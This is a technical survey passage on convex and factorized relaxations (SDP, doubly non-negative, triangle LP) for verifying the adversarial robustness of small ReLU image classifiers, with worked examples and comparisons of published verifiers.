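where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W and the second factor is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the inverse. The conditions are that τ is below gₘᵢₙ/(2 + 2κ), and that no entry of Wx̂ differs from the target by as much as gₘᵢₙ²/(2τκ). The relaxation is also exact in the trivial case where x̂ itself meets the target.

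Zhang calls the assumptions mild, but they exclude most of the layers that a verifier would be used on. The smallest target entry has to be positive, so every neuron in the layer must be on at the target, whereas trained ReLU layers usually have many neurons off for any given image. Since κ is never below 1, the tolerance also has to be less than a quarter of the smallest target entry. WWᵀ has an inverse only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs, and none of the first layers in Zhang's own experiments meets that requirement. The small networks have 50 neurons for 49 input pixels, and the convolutional one has thousands of neurons for 784. The theorem therefore does not cover the exactness that Zhang observed in those experiments.

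### Why a second layer loosens the relaxation

Zhang uses the smallest possible example, a second ReLU applied to the output of the first, to explain why the relaxation is loose for deeper networks. The second ReLU changes nothing in the real network because its input is already non-negative. The correct answer to the attack problem therefore stays the same, but the relaxation becomes looser.

With one ReLU, its output vector **y** has to lie in a ball of radius τ around the target. With two, **y** is the input of the second ReLU, so it has to lie beyond the hyperbola instead. For a negative x̂, Zhang shows that the smallest change to the input that can produce a given **y** is

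‖**y**‖ + |x̂| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between **y** and the value axis. Tilting **y** away from the axis makes the second term smaller, so the relaxed attacker benefits from spread unless the first term grows fast enough to cancel the gain. On the ball it often does, because the point closest to the origin lies on the axis and the surface curves away from the origin on both sides. The hyperbola bends around the origin, so **y** can tilt a long way without becoming much longer.

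The table applies these formulas to x̂ = −1 and g = 1. The numbers are original calculations, not results from Zhang's paper.

| Tolerance τ | True distance | SDP with one ReLU | SDP with two ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.76 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.43 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.04 | 0.45 |

With two ReLUs, the relaxation is loose at every tolerance between 0 and 1, including those below 1/2, where it is exact with one ReLU.

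The last row shows how the second layer makes the relaxation loose. The optimal input vector is (−1, 0.45), which keeps the input's value at −1 and only adds spread. The first ReLU turns this into (0, 0.45), whose value is zero. The second ReLU turns part of the remaining spread into value and outputs about (0.22, 0.18), just within 0.8 of the target. A real network with input −1 would output zero.

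This argument covers a chain of single neurons, and Zhang doesn't prove that every network with several layers has a loose relaxation. If the image already meets the target, however, the minimum is zero and the SDP finds it at any depth.

### BM2 on a convolutional network

Zhang wrote a rank-2 factorized solver, BM2, to test the theory on a network too large for MOSEK. BM2 minimizes the squared length of the change to the input, including the input's spread. It uses fmincon, a general-purpose MATLAB solver, and starts from normally distributed random numbers.

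BM2 checks for global optimality without computing a slack matrix. If the input's spread is zero at the solution, the ReLU constraints force every later spread to be zero. One column of the factor is then redundant, so if the solution also meets the second-order conditions, it is globally optimal by the previous section's argument about dependent columns. If the solver stops while the input's spread is not zero, or needs more than 300 iterations or function calls, BM2 restarts from a new random point. It gives up after five failures.

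The network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters of size 4 × 4 that move two pixels at a time, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. Its inputs are full-size MNIST images. The first layer alone has at least 2,704 ReLUs (the exact number depends on the padding around the image), so the matrix X for that layer has at least 3,489 rows. That is more than three times the size that Chiu and Zhang describe as close to MOSEK's limit.

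Zhang tested the first layer alone, then the first two, and so on, with a range of tolerances and 1,000 instances in each case. Every instance took a new image as x̂ and used the network's response to the previous image as the target, so the target was always reachable. A solution counted as exact if the largest eigenvalue of X was more than 1,000 times the second largest. BM2 reached a 100% success rate with one layer but never succeeded with two or more. Each instance took 15 to 60 minutes on a four-core processor.

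BM2 succeeded less often at very large and very small tolerances, even with one layer, partly because the squared distance in the target constraint caused numerical trouble. When BM2 fails, the relaxation may be loose, or the solver may have stopped at a bad local minimum. Zhang reports that BM2 consistently succeeded whenever the relaxation was exact, usually within 80 iterations of the first attempt, but acknowledges that nothing guarantees this.

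The zero for the deeper convolutional networks probably reflects a loose relaxation rather than local minima, because the same pattern appeared on a smaller network with MOSEK, a solver that doesn't get stuck in local minima. The smaller network had three layers of 50 neurons and was trained on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Zhang could use MOSEK on it after splitting X into a smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, and each instance took 5 to 20 minutes. The relaxation was again mostly exact for one layer, with the most failures at intermediate tolerances, and mostly loose for several.

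Zhang also tried the original attack problem by moving the target away while increasing τ. The relaxation was usually loose, so BM2 usually failed, and Zhang went back to MOSEK and a network with a single layer of 50 neurons. In the plotted results, the SDP was exact for τ between 0.07 and 0.4 and again from 60 upwards, but loose in between. Even in that loose range, the input values in the SDP's solution made the network misclassify the image. A loose relaxation can therefore be a good way to find an attack, though it doesn't prove robustness.

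When the relaxation is loose, BM2 returns a local solution and no lower bound, so it can't verify a typical network with several layers.

### Counting proofs under a Euclidean limit

Chiu and Zhang's verifier does return lower bounds, and their experiments count how many images it can prove robust. They first released the work as *Overcoming the Convex Relaxation Barrier for Neural Network Verification* (2022). They tested three MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, on the first 1,000 images that the network classified correctly. They ran the experiments on a laptop with an Apple M1 chip and solved the factorized problems with Knitro, starting from the result of a PGD attack.

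ADV-MNIST is the network trained to resist attacks. When the attacker could change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.0, PGD found successful attacks on 226 of the 1,000 images, so at most 774 can be robust. The table compares the two factorized verifiers with two others. LP-Full is the triangle LP with preactivation bounds also computed by LPs. α,β-CROWN is a widely used verifier that combines fast linear bounds with branch and bound, run here with a 300-second limit. Its figures come from the 2023 paper and don't cover later versions.

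| Verifier | Images proved robust | Images neither proved nor broken |
|---|---|---|
| BM-Full | 762 | 12 |
| BM | 757 | 17 |
| α,β-CROWN | 672 | 102 |
| LP-Full | 209 | 565 |

The true number of robust images is therefore between 762 and 774. BM-Full proved at least 98.4% of them robust, and possibly all, since PGD may have missed adversarial examples for all 12 undecided images. LP-Full proved about 27% of the images that survived PGD. This weak result is consistent with Salman and colleagues' earlier finding that even the best LP left a large gap on a PGD-trained network of the same size.

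The result for BM is more surprising, because BM uses no preactivation bounds in its relaxation, yet it verified more than three times as many images as an LP that had the best bounds LPs can supply. Almost all of the improvement must come from the links between neurons that the SDP keeps and the triangle LP discards. Adding preactivation bounds to BM verified only five more images. Computing those bounds takes a lot of extra work, since the second hidden layer alone needs 200 LPs per image to find a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. On this network and at this radius, BM without them looks like the better choice.

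Raghunathan and colleagues had found the opposite, that without limits on the hidden neurons, the SDP was useless on their networks. Their tests limited the change to each pixel separately and used networks with three hidden layers instead of two, either of which could explain the different result.

This high success rate is also compatible with Zhang's finding that the relaxation was never exact for two layers of the convolutional network, because a proof of robustness doesn't require exactness. A loose bound prevents a proof only when the margin is smaller than the gap. Judging by the counts, this happened for at most 12 of the 774 images with BM-Full, but the counts don't show how large the gap was for the others.

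### When each pixel has its own limit

The ranking is different when the attacker can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. On ADV-MNIST with a limit of 0.13 per pixel, α,β-CROWN proved 673 images robust and ran far faster than the factorized method, which proved 632. Chiu and Zhang claim at the start of their paper that all existing approaches have significant trouble certifying adversarially trained models, but their Euclidean results support this much better than their per-pixel results do.

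One likely reason for the difference in speed is the number of constraints. A Euclidean limit adds a single quadratic constraint to the factorized problem, while separate limits add one for each of the 784 pixels. Linear bounds, by contrast, are easy to compute under separate limits, because each pixel can take its worst value independently. A Euclidean limit restricts the combined size of the changes to all pixels, and a method that handles one neuron at a time does not keep track of how the attacker has distributed those changes.

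Branch and bound can also keep tightening the bound by splitting on undecided ReLUs, so α,β-CROWN can in principle settle any image given enough time. BM and BM-Full can't improve on the minimum of a fixed SDP, however long they run.

The two counts don't show whether the methods succeed on the same images. If some of the 632 are not among the 673, running α,β-CROWN first and then the SDP on the images it leaves undecided would verify more images than either method alone. This order would also save time, since α,β-CROWN is much faster here.

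### Deeper networks

Chiu and Zhang also tested networks with four, six and nine hidden layers. Under a Euclidean limit, BM lost its advantage as depth increased, and at nine layers its bound was worse than LP-Full's. BM-Full's bound stayed tighter than LP-Full's.

The two-ReLU example suggests that this happens because the effect of spread can build up from layer to layer in BM. The triangle LP is also loose, but it has proven upper and lower bounds at every neuron, so its error can't grow in the same way. BM-Full has similar bounds.

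This result conflicts with an argument in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), which holds that the SDP's advantage over LP methods grows with the number of hidden layers because the semidefinite constraint links the ReLUs together. The paper also says that the SDP still leaves a significant gap in most settings. At nine layers, the links alone didn't preserve BM's advantage, but BM-Full remained ahead, so the argument may hold for SDPs that include preactivation bounds.

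Ueda and colleagues propose deleting the limits on hidden neurons so that interior-point solvers finish more often. This is essentially the step from BM-Full to BM, and on Chiu and Zhang's nine-layer network the SDP loses its advantage over the LP when that step is taken. Finishing more often is of little use if the resulting bound is weaker than the LP's, so for deep networks it would be better to keep the limits and find a solver that can handle them.

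Knitro with a thin factor may be such a solver, but the evidence is limited because Chiu and Zhang tested networks of at most nine layers, while Ueda and colleagues saw the sharpest failures at ten or more. The missing interior could also affect BM-Full through its multipliers.

### Running time and missing comparisons

The tighter bounds take longer to compute. Chiu and Zhang report a slowdown of 5 to 10 times, but some rows of their results exceed that range, so the figure seems typical of their easier cases rather than an upper limit. A user with thousands of images to verify would probably try a faster method first and use the factorized SDP only on the images it fails to verify.

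Their tables don't include an interior-point solve of the same SDP. There is still little doubt about the bounds, since the multipliers prove them and a small duality gap shows that the solver has reached the SDP's minimum. But without that solve, the tables don't show the speedup, and avoiding the interior-point method is the main reason to factorize. The comparison should have been possible, because the matrix for these networks is close to MOSEK's limit but within it. The 25 minutes per image that Raghunathan and colleagues reported can't serve as a baseline, because they used a different computer, a larger network and an SDP with additional constraints.

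The factorized verifier has also not been tested on a larger network, where its advantage over an interior-point method should be greatest. Zhang's convolutional network was several times larger than the three main networks in the 2023 paper, but Zhang used the factorized solver there only to test exactness, not to compute robustness bounds, and each instance took up to an hour. Two years after the factorized verifier appeared, *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still described SDP verifiers as limited to small models by their cubic running time.

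## Can the tighter doubly non-negative relaxation be factorized too?

A factorized verifier can't prove more than its SDP allows, so the images that BM-Full leaves undecided need a tighter relaxation. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) derives one by writing verification as a convex problem with no relaxation gap and then relaxing a single condition. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues factorized that relaxation and called the method (DNN)². On small random networks it usually finds the exact margin, but proving the margin is exact still requires an SDP as large as the one the factorization avoids.

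### Verification as a completely positive program

Take a ReLU with preactivation z and output y. Brown and colleagues split it into a positive part y⁺ = y and a negative part y⁻ = y − z, so that the ReLU becomes

y⁺ ≥ 0, y⁻ ≥ 0, y⁺ − y⁻ = z, y⁺y⁻ = 0.

They split the inputs the same way and turn each input limit into an equation with a non-negative slack variable. If an input x lies between l and u, the slacks are s = u − x and t = x − l. The network is now a list of linear equations in non-negative variables, plus one constraint per split that the product of its two parts is zero.

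As before, the vector v contains the constant 1 and all the variables, and X = vvᵀ. Since v has no negative entries, X is completely positive, meaning that X = BBᵀ for some matrix B without negative entries. Brown and colleagues drop the requirement that X has rank one and keep complete positivity. They also impose every linear equation both in its original form and squared. They use a theorem by Burer on nonconvex quadratic programs to prove that the minimum of this completely positive program equals the true minimum.

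The squared equations are essential to the proof. Write one of the linear equations as aᵀx = b, where x holds all the variables except the constant. For the k-th column of B, let ξₖ be the entry in the constant's row and let αₖ be aᵀ times the other entries. The condition X(1, 1) = 1, the equation and its square then become

Σξₖ² = 1, Σξₖαₖ = b, Σαₖ² = b².

It follows that Σ(αₖ − bξₖ)² = b² − 2b² + b² = 0, so αₖ = bξₖ for every k. Dividing a column by its ξₖ therefore gives a vector that satisfies all the network's linear equations. The entry X(y⁺, y⁻) is zero and is also a sum of non-negative products, one per column, so each product is zero. Every rescaled column is then a real run of the network. The objective is an average of the leads in these runs, weighted by ξₖ², and an average can't be lower than the smallest lead. (A column with ξₖ = 0 doesn't affect the objective.)

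This program is convex, but it isn't easy to solve. Even testing whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

### Relaxing to doubly non-negative matrices

A completely positive matrix has no negative eigenvalues and no negative entries. Matrices with these two properties are called doubly non-negative. The doubly non-negative relaxation requires only these properties instead of complete positivity, so it is an SDP with the extra constraint X(i, j) ≥ 0 for every entry.

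The columns of a factor still satisfy the linear equations, because the argument above didn't use their signs. But a column may now contain negative entries, so the products of y⁺ and y⁻ can cancel across columns without each being zero, and the columns needn't be real runs. The bounds are ordered as follows:

true margin = completely positive minimum ≥ doubly non-negative minimum ≥ basic SDP minimum.

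The last inequality holds when each input has its own limits, because X(s, t) ≥ 0 is then the basic SDP's quadratic constraint (u − x)(x − l) ≥ 0. Brown and colleagues assume an input region with flat sides, such as a box. This excludes the Euclidean ball, the setting in which Chiu and Zhang's verifier did best.

The neuron from the earlier examples shows what non-negativity can add (this calculation isn't from either paper). Its input x ranges from −1.6 to 0.4, and the basic SDP allows an output of 5/12 although the true maximum is 0.4. With s = 0.4 − x:

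1. X(y⁺, y⁻) = 0 and y⁻ = y⁺ − x, so X(y⁺, y⁺) = X(y⁺, x).
2. X(y⁺, s) ≥ 0, so X(y⁺, x) ≤ 0.4 · X(1, y⁺).
3. X has no negative eigenvalues, so X(1, y⁺)² ≤ X(y⁺, y⁺).

Together these give X(1, y⁺)² ≤ 0.4 · X(1, y⁺). The output is at most 0.4, and the relaxation is exact.

For any neuron in the first hidden layer, the first two steps give X(y⁺, y⁺) ≤ u · X(1, y⁺), where u is the neuron's upper limit from interval arithmetic. Raghunathan and colleagues had to add this constraint separately. The argument doesn't extend to later layers, because the outputs that feed them have no slack variable for an upper limit. In a deep network, nothing guarantees that the doubly non-negative relaxation is tighter than an SDP with good preactivation bounds. Brown and colleagues claim only that their relaxation is typically the tightest.

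The doubly non-negative relaxation was often exact on 100 random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output. Weights and biases were drawn between −1 and 1, each input ranged from −1 to 0.1, and a mixed-integer solver computed the true minimum. The relative error rose to between 243 and 51,000 without the condition that entries be non-negative, and to between 63 and 40,000 when that condition was kept but the squared equations linking the layers were dropped.

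These errors exaggerate how much non-negativity among the hidden neurons matters. In this formulation, only the non-negativity constraints on entries such as X(s, t) limit an input's spread, so removing them all lets the spread grow without bound. Earlier SDPs keep a separate quadratic limit on the inputs or add limits on the hidden neurons, and Brown and colleagues found much smaller errors for them. Comparing the new relaxation with those SDPs is more informative, and still favours it. The SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues was never exact and LayerSDP was only sometimes exact, and the median gaps of the earlier SDPs were all orders of magnitude larger than the new relaxation's.

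### What two columns can represent

Zhang and colleagues write X = UUᵀ, which ensures that X has no negative eigenvalues, and require every entry of X to be non-negative. They use a U with two columns throughout.

If U has two columns, each of its rows is a vector in the plane. No two rows have a negative inner product, so the angle between any two is at most 90 degrees. A rotation can therefore move all the rows into the quadrant where both coordinates are non-negative, and rotating U doesn't change X. So every doubly non-negative matrix of rank two is completely positive, as Brandts and Křížek (2016) note in *Factorization of CP-rank-3 Completely Positive Matrices*. *When does cp-rank equal rank?* (2013) gives the same proof. If U has three or more columns, such a rotation may not exist.

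Combined with Brown and colleagues' theorem, this makes (DNN)² an exact restatement of the attack problem, a consequence that Zhang and colleagues don't discuss. Any feasible two-column factor is also feasible for the exact program, so its objective value is never below the true margin. The true worst-case input also gives a feasible factor, so the global minimum at rank two equals the true margin. A local solver applied to (DNN)² therefore searches for adversarial examples, as PGD does. A negative objective value gives an adversarial example, because at least one of the two rescaled columns is a real run of the network in which the correct class's lead is no higher than that value.

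A positive value doesn't prove robustness on its own, because it is an upper bound on the margin. If multipliers prove that the factor solves the doubly non-negative relaxation, the value is also a lower bound, so it equals the true margin. If the relaxation is loose, no two-column factor can reach its minimum, so no such multipliers exist at rank two. In the basic SDP, by contrast, two columns are enough to go below the true margin, as they did for the single neuron.

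### Why the solver's multipliers may not work

Chiu and Zhang could build the slack matrix S from the multipliers Knitro returned, because LICQ makes those multipliers unique. But Zhang and colleagues explain that LICQ fails for the doubly non-negative relaxation because many of the non-negativity constraints are active at once.

When U represents a real run of the network, the gradients of the active constraints are far from linearly independent. One of the two parts of each ReLU is zero, so its row of U is zero. The inner product of that row with every other row is then also zero, which gives one active constraint per row of X. The gradients of these constraints can be nonzero only in the r entries of the zero row, so at most r of them can be linearly independent. With r = 2 and hundreds of rows, almost all are redundant.

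The squared equations would break LICQ even without the non-negativity constraints. A squared equation and its linear version together require ‖cᵀU‖² = 0, where c contains the equation's coefficients and has −b in the position of the constant. The gradient of ‖cᵀU‖² is zero wherever the equation holds.

Many sets of multipliers therefore fit the same U, but Knitro returns only one. That set can fail the eigenvalue test even when another would pass, as with the single ReLU at centre −0.4. In (DNN)² this can happen at every neuron, so a failed test is inconclusive, and adding a column to U may not help.

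### Searching for a certificate

Instead of accepting Knitro's multipliers, Zhang and colleagues keep U fixed and look for the best ones. They maximize the smallest eigenvalue of S over all multipliers that meet three conditions:

- SU = 0.
- The multiplier of every inequality is non-negative.
- The multiplier of every inequality that isn't active is zero.

(Their own sign convention makes the inequality multipliers non-positive.) The search is a convex problem. The smallest eigenvalue of S is the minimum of qᵀSq over all unit vectors q, and each qᵀSq is linear in the multipliers. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so maximizing it can't get stuck at a bad local maximum. With an extra variable θ for the eigenvalue, the search becomes an SDP:

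maximize θ subject to S − θI having no negative eigenvalues, and the three conditions.

Knitro's solution is only approximate, and for a slightly wrong U there may be no multipliers that satisfy the first and third conditions exactly. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow small violations. The absolute values of the entries of SU can add up to at most ε₁, and the products of each inequality's multiplier with its slack can add up to at most ε₂ in absolute value. They set both tolerances from the violations that Knitro's multipliers leave, so those multipliers remain candidates.

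If the search reaches θ ≥ 0, S has no negative eigenvalue and U is globally optimal, up to the tolerances. Without tolerances, θ can't be positive, because SU = 0 gives S a zero eigenvalue. With tolerances, θ can't exceed ε₁, so a successful search ends with θ almost exactly zero. This bound follows from multiplying S − θI by U on both sides and taking the trace, since U has length at least 1.

A negative maximum is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues state that it proves U isn't optimal if the relaxation satisfies a suitable condition, such as Slater's condition, which here means strict feasibility. But Brown and colleagues' relaxation isn't strictly feasible, because it imposes linear equations together with their squares. Every feasible X therefore satisfies cᵀXc = 0, with c as above, and so has a zero eigenvalue. Hou, Tang and Toh (2025) show this for a general class of such problems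 in *A low-rank augmented Lagrangian method for doubly nonnegative relaxations*. Without strict feasibility, optimal multipliers may not exist, and then even a perfect search would reject an optimal U.

### Tests on random networks

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of random networks as Brown and colleagues, with two inputs between −1 and 0.1 and weights and biases between −1 and 1. In one set of experiments they varied the width of a single hidden layer, and in another they varied the number of hidden layers, each with four neurons. They drew 100 networks per configuration. They solved the factorized problem with Knitro, starting from the network's state at the midpoint of the input region. They used MOSEK for the SDPs, including the certificate search, and a mixed-integer solver for the exact answers.

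| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Global optimum recovered, one hidden layer of ten neurons | 95% of queries |
| Global optimum recovered, across configurations | 84–100% of queries |
| Doubly non-negative relaxation exact | all but two instances |
| Value matched the exact answer but stayed uncertified | 0.075% of queries |

The third row is the strongest evidence for the doubly non-negative relaxation. The basic SDP's bounds became looser as these networks grew wider or deeper, while the tighter relaxation almost always stayed exact. All the networks were tiny and untrained, though, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays exact for larger, trained ones.

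The plots also show (DNN)² staying within 10⁻⁴ of the exact answer in most cases, but the box plots for the wider and deeper networks leave out the solutions that the search identified as local optima. The certified solutions that remain must match the true margin, because a certified two-column solution is always exact. The share of queries that received a certificate is therefore more informative than the plotted error. In the worst configuration, about one query in six ended without the global optimum, and the value Knitro returned for those queries is only an upper bound on the margin.

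Zhang and colleagues report that the search never certified a suboptimal solution, as expected from a sufficient condition with small tolerances. They attribute the 0.075% failure rate to MOSEK timing out before it found suitable multipliers. They don't give the total number of queries, but even one failure at that rate would imply more than 1,300.

When (DNN)² stops at a local optimum, the natural remedy is to add a column to U and continue, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. Chiu and Zhang's step can't be used unchanged, because it relies on LICQ to repair the constraints, and a new column with mixed signs can make some entries of UUᵀ negative.

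### Does it scale?

The case for scalability rests on one timing test. For increasing k, Zhang and colleagues built networks with k inputs, k hidden layers of k neurons and k outputs, set all weights to 1 and all biases to 0, and allowed a single input point. (DNN)² was slower than MOSEK for small k, but its running time grew much more slowly as k increased. MOSEK ran out of memory at k = 11, where the network has only 143 neurons, counting inputs and outputs.

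Verification is unnecessary for a single input point, because running the network once gives the answer. If this test also started from the network's state at the midpoint of the input region, as the others did, Knitro began at the solution. The timings would then mostly measure how long Knitro takes to set up the problem and confirm a solution, rather than how long it takes to find one. They also exclude the certificate search.

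MOSEK failed because the problem has too many constraints. Splitting 143 neurons gives a matrix with 287 rows before any slack variables. That matrix has about 41,000 distinct entries, each with its own constraint. An interior-point method that gives each constraint a multiplier has to solve a linear system with about 1.7 billion coefficients, which take up roughly 14 gigabytes in double precision. Zhang and colleagues say the computation in interior-point methods grows with the cube of the matrix size, but Hou and colleagues give O(n⁶) per iteration for this class of relaxations. MOSEK is therefore a weak baseline. According to Hou and colleagues, SDPNAL+, a convex solver designed for such problems, is quite effective for matrices of up to about 2,000 rows.

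The factorization reduces the number of variables but not the number of constraints. At k = 11 the factor has only 574 numbers before slack variables, but the 41,000 constraints remain. Zhang and colleagues describe the growth in running time as linear, but it can't stay linear if the solver checks every entry of UUᵀ, because the number of entries grows with n². For an MNIST classifier with 200 ReLUs and separate limits on each pixel, Brown and colleagues' formulation has 3,537 rows. A two-column factor would hold about 7,000 numbers, subject to about 6.3 million non-negativity constraints. The basic SDP has 1,385 constraints in the same setting.

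Hou and colleagues' solver, RNNAL, uses an augmented Lagrangian to penalize negative entries and violations of the zero-product constraints, and satisfies the other constraints exactly. It applies the linear equations directly to each column of the factor instead of squaring them, which avoids the zero gradients described above. It also adjusts the rank as it runs and recovers multipliers for the convex problem, and Hou and colleagues prove that it converges to a global solution. The problems it covers can include pairs of variables whose product must be zero, as in the split ReLU. RNNAL therefore looks like a natural solver for Brown and colleagues' relaxation, but neither Hou and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tried it on neural networks.

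The certificate search is a larger obstacle than solving the factorized problem. It is an SDP with the same matrix size as the relaxation, so solving it with MOSEK brings back the computation that the factorization avoided. *Certifiably Correct Range-Aided SLAM* (2023), which applies factorization to robot localization and mapping, described this kind of search as computationally intractable at the sizes it needed. Knowing U doesn't shrink the search much. In a real run of the network, about half the variables are zero, so about three quarters of the entries of X are zero, and the multipliers of all those entries remain free.

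Zhang and colleagues reply that they chose an interior-point method for validation and that the certificate doesn't inherently require one. Any multipliers whose S has no negative eigenvalue are enough, so the search can stop as soon as it finds some. Stopping early saves little computation for an exact certificate, because the largest possible θ is zero and multipliers that pass the test have already reached it. Even the tolerances leave a margin of at most ε₁.

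Stopping the search early makes more sense if the aim is only to prove robustness. Chiu and Zhang's weak-duality bound also works with non-negativity constraints, and it stays valid when an eigenvalue is slightly negative, with a penalty of R² times the eigenvalue's size. The search can then stop as soon as the bound is positive, which may be long before the search reaches θ = 0. A first-order method could run this search without an interior-point solver. But non-negativity multipliers can link any two neurons, so they may fill in the zero blocks that make multiplying S by a vector fast. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested such a search, and they describe scaling up the certificate search as the remaining step towards a complete verifier.

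## Does the same idea help with linear-programming relaxations?

Unlike the SDP, the triangle LP has only about one variable per input and neuron, so there is almost nothing to compress. A nonconvex reformulation can still remove constraints. *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems* (Bunel, Hinder and colleagues, 2020) gives one in which the only constraint on each variable is its own interval. This can make the LP faster to solve, but its minimum stays the same, so the convex relaxation barrier still applies.

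### Squaring the variables

An LP can be written as an SDP whose matrix X is diagonal, with the LP's non-negative variables as the diagonal entries. The rank of X is then the number of nonzero variables, so a thin factor can represent an LP solution only if nearly all its variables are zero.

Verification LPs don't have such solutions. The following count, which isn't from a published paper, shows this for the MNIST classifier with 200 ReLUs, assuming each pixel has its own limits and every ReLU is undecided. Written with only non-negative variables, the triangle LP has 2,168 variables: two per pixel, for the gaps to its lower and upper limits, and three per ReLU, for the gaps to the edges of the triangle. A pixel can't be at both of its limits, and no point lies on all three edges of a triangle, so at least 784 + 200 = 984 variables are positive at every feasible point. A factor U would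 need at least 984 columns, and so more than two million entries, to represent 2,168 numbers.

The sensible way to factorize a diagonal matrix is one entry at a time, with xᵢ = vᵢ². This replaces each variable with another, so the number of variables stays the same. *On Squared-Variable Formulations* (Ding and Wright, 2023) analyses the substitution for the standard LP, which minimizes cᵀx subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0. Squaring guarantees x ≥ 0, but the equations Ax = b remain. The MNIST example has 1,184 of these equations, one for each pixel and two for each ReLU.

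The squared LP has a much simpler guarantee than the factorized SDP. Let sᵢ be the multiplier of the equation xᵢ = vᵢ². The first-order conditions require sᵢvᵢ = 0, so when vᵢ is zero, sᵢ can have either sign. A negative sᵢ means that raising xᵢ would improve the objective, but the derivative with respect to vᵢ is zero, so a gradient method won't move vᵢ. The second-order conditions rule out a negative sᵢ, because moving vᵢ from zero to t changes the Lagrangian by sᵢt². Ding and Wright use this to prove that every second-order point solves both the LP and its dual, with no rank threshold and no exceptional cost matrices.

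Solving the squared LP doesn't reduce the computation per step, however. Ding and Wright apply sequential quadratic programming (SQP), which solves a quadratic approximation of the problem at every step, to the squared LP and compare it with an interior-point method for the original LP. Both methods solve a linear system with a matrix of the form ADAᵀ, where D is diagonal. When x is feasible and equals v² exactly, they compute the same change in the multipliers, and the SQP step in x is twice as long. *Optimization over convex polyhedra via Hadamard parametrizations* (2024) also warns that the squared feasible set can have singular points, and that common algorithms for it rely on the linear independence constraint qualification (LICQ), which may fail.

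No published work appears to apply the factorization X = UUᵀ directly to a verification LP, and the counts above suggest why.

### Replacing constraints with fractions

Bunel and colleagues start from the order in which a network computes its neurons. Their method covers convex problems in which each variable yᵢ lies between two limits that depend only on earlier variables:

lowᵢ(earlier variables) ≤ yᵢ ≤ highᵢ(earlier variables),

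where lowᵢ is convex and highᵢ is concave. They call such problems stagewise, and besides network verification they mention optimal control and isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing sequence to data. In the triangle LP, z is again a ReLU's preactivation and y its output. The lower limit is max{0, z} and the upper limit is the sloping edge, u(z − l)/(u − l).

The reformulation stores each yᵢ as a fraction θᵢ of the way from its lower limit to its upper one:

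yᵢ = (1 − θᵢ) · lowᵢ + θᵢ · highᵢ, with 0 ≤ θᵢ ≤ 1.

The variables are now the inputs and the fractions. If each pixel has its own limits, every remaining constraint is an interval for a single variable, so the projection step in projected gradient descent only clips each variable to its interval. A forward pass through the network computes the neuron values from the inputs and fractions, and a backward pass computes the gradient. The problem becomes nonconvex because yᵢ contains products of θᵢ with functions of earlier variables, which depend on their own fractions.

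The substitution works only if lowᵢ never exceeds highᵢ, which for a ReLU means z must stay between l and u. Preactivation bounds from interval arithmetic guarantee this. Tighter bounds from another method may not, because the relaxed network can reach values of z that the real network can't.

The table compares this with the factorized SDP on the MNIST classifier, again with separate pixel limits and every ReLU undecided. The LP counts use one variable for each input and each neuron.

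| | Basic SDP, factorized at rank 10 | Triangle LP, rewritten with fractions |
|---|---|---|
| Variables before | 486,591 | 984 |
| Variables after | 9,860 | 984 |
| Conditions removed | no negative eigenvalues | 400 constraints that link neurons |
| Conditions left | the ReLU equations and inequalities, and the input limits | one interval per variable |
| Best bound it can prove | SDP minimum | LP minimum |

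Bunel and colleagues discuss Burer-Monteiro factorization as related work and contrast their method with it. Both methods replace a convex problem with a nonconvex one, so each requires showing that a local solver can still find the global minimum.

### When a local minimum is global

For smooth limits, a short argument shows when this works. Let λᵢ be the derivative of the objective with respect to yᵢ, with all later fractions held fixed. Changing θᵢ moves yᵢ at the rate highᵢ − lowᵢ, so the derivative with respect to θᵢ is

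λᵢ(highᵢ − lowᵢ).

Suppose projected gradient descent has stopped at a point where every highᵢ is above its lowᵢ. Then θᵢ must be 0 if λᵢ is positive and 1 if λᵢ is negative, since otherwise moving θᵢ toward that value would improve the objective. Each yᵢ with a nonzero λᵢ is therefore at the limit that stops it from improving the objective further, and the size of λᵢ is a valid multiplier for that limit. Together with the conditions on the inputs, these are the optimality conditions of the original convex problem, so the point is a global minimum.

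This reasoning fails where the two limits meet, which for the triangle happens at two corners, z = l and z = u. There θᵢ has no effect on yᵢ, so the derivative with respect to θᵢ is zero, and θᵢ can keep a value that gives the earlier variables a misleading gradient.

The neuron from the earlier examples shows the problem (this calculation is also original). Its input x ranges from −1.6 to 0.4, and the triangle's sloping edge is 0.2(x + 1.6). Suppose the correct class leads by 0.4 + 0.1x − y. The worst case is x = y = 0.4, where the lead is 0.04, and the triangle LP finds exactly this value. With the fraction θ, the output is

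y = (1 − θ) max{0, x} + 0.2θ(x + 1.6).

From x = −0.6 and θ = 0.5, projected gradient descent with step size 1 raises θ to 1 in three steps and reaches x = 0.4 after twelve. From x = −1.5 and θ = 0, it fails. The first step moves x to −1.6 and θ to 0.02, and the two limits now meet at y = 0. For x near −1.6, the lead is

0.24 + (0.1 − 0.2θ)(x + 1.6),

which can't fall below 0.24 as long as θ stays under 0.5. The solver has reached a genuine local minimum with a lead of 0.24, six times the true margin.

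The remedy in this example is to set θ to 1, because the lead falls as y rises. This leaves y at zero, because the limits coincide, but it reverses the derivative with respect to x, so the solver can move on to x = 0.4.

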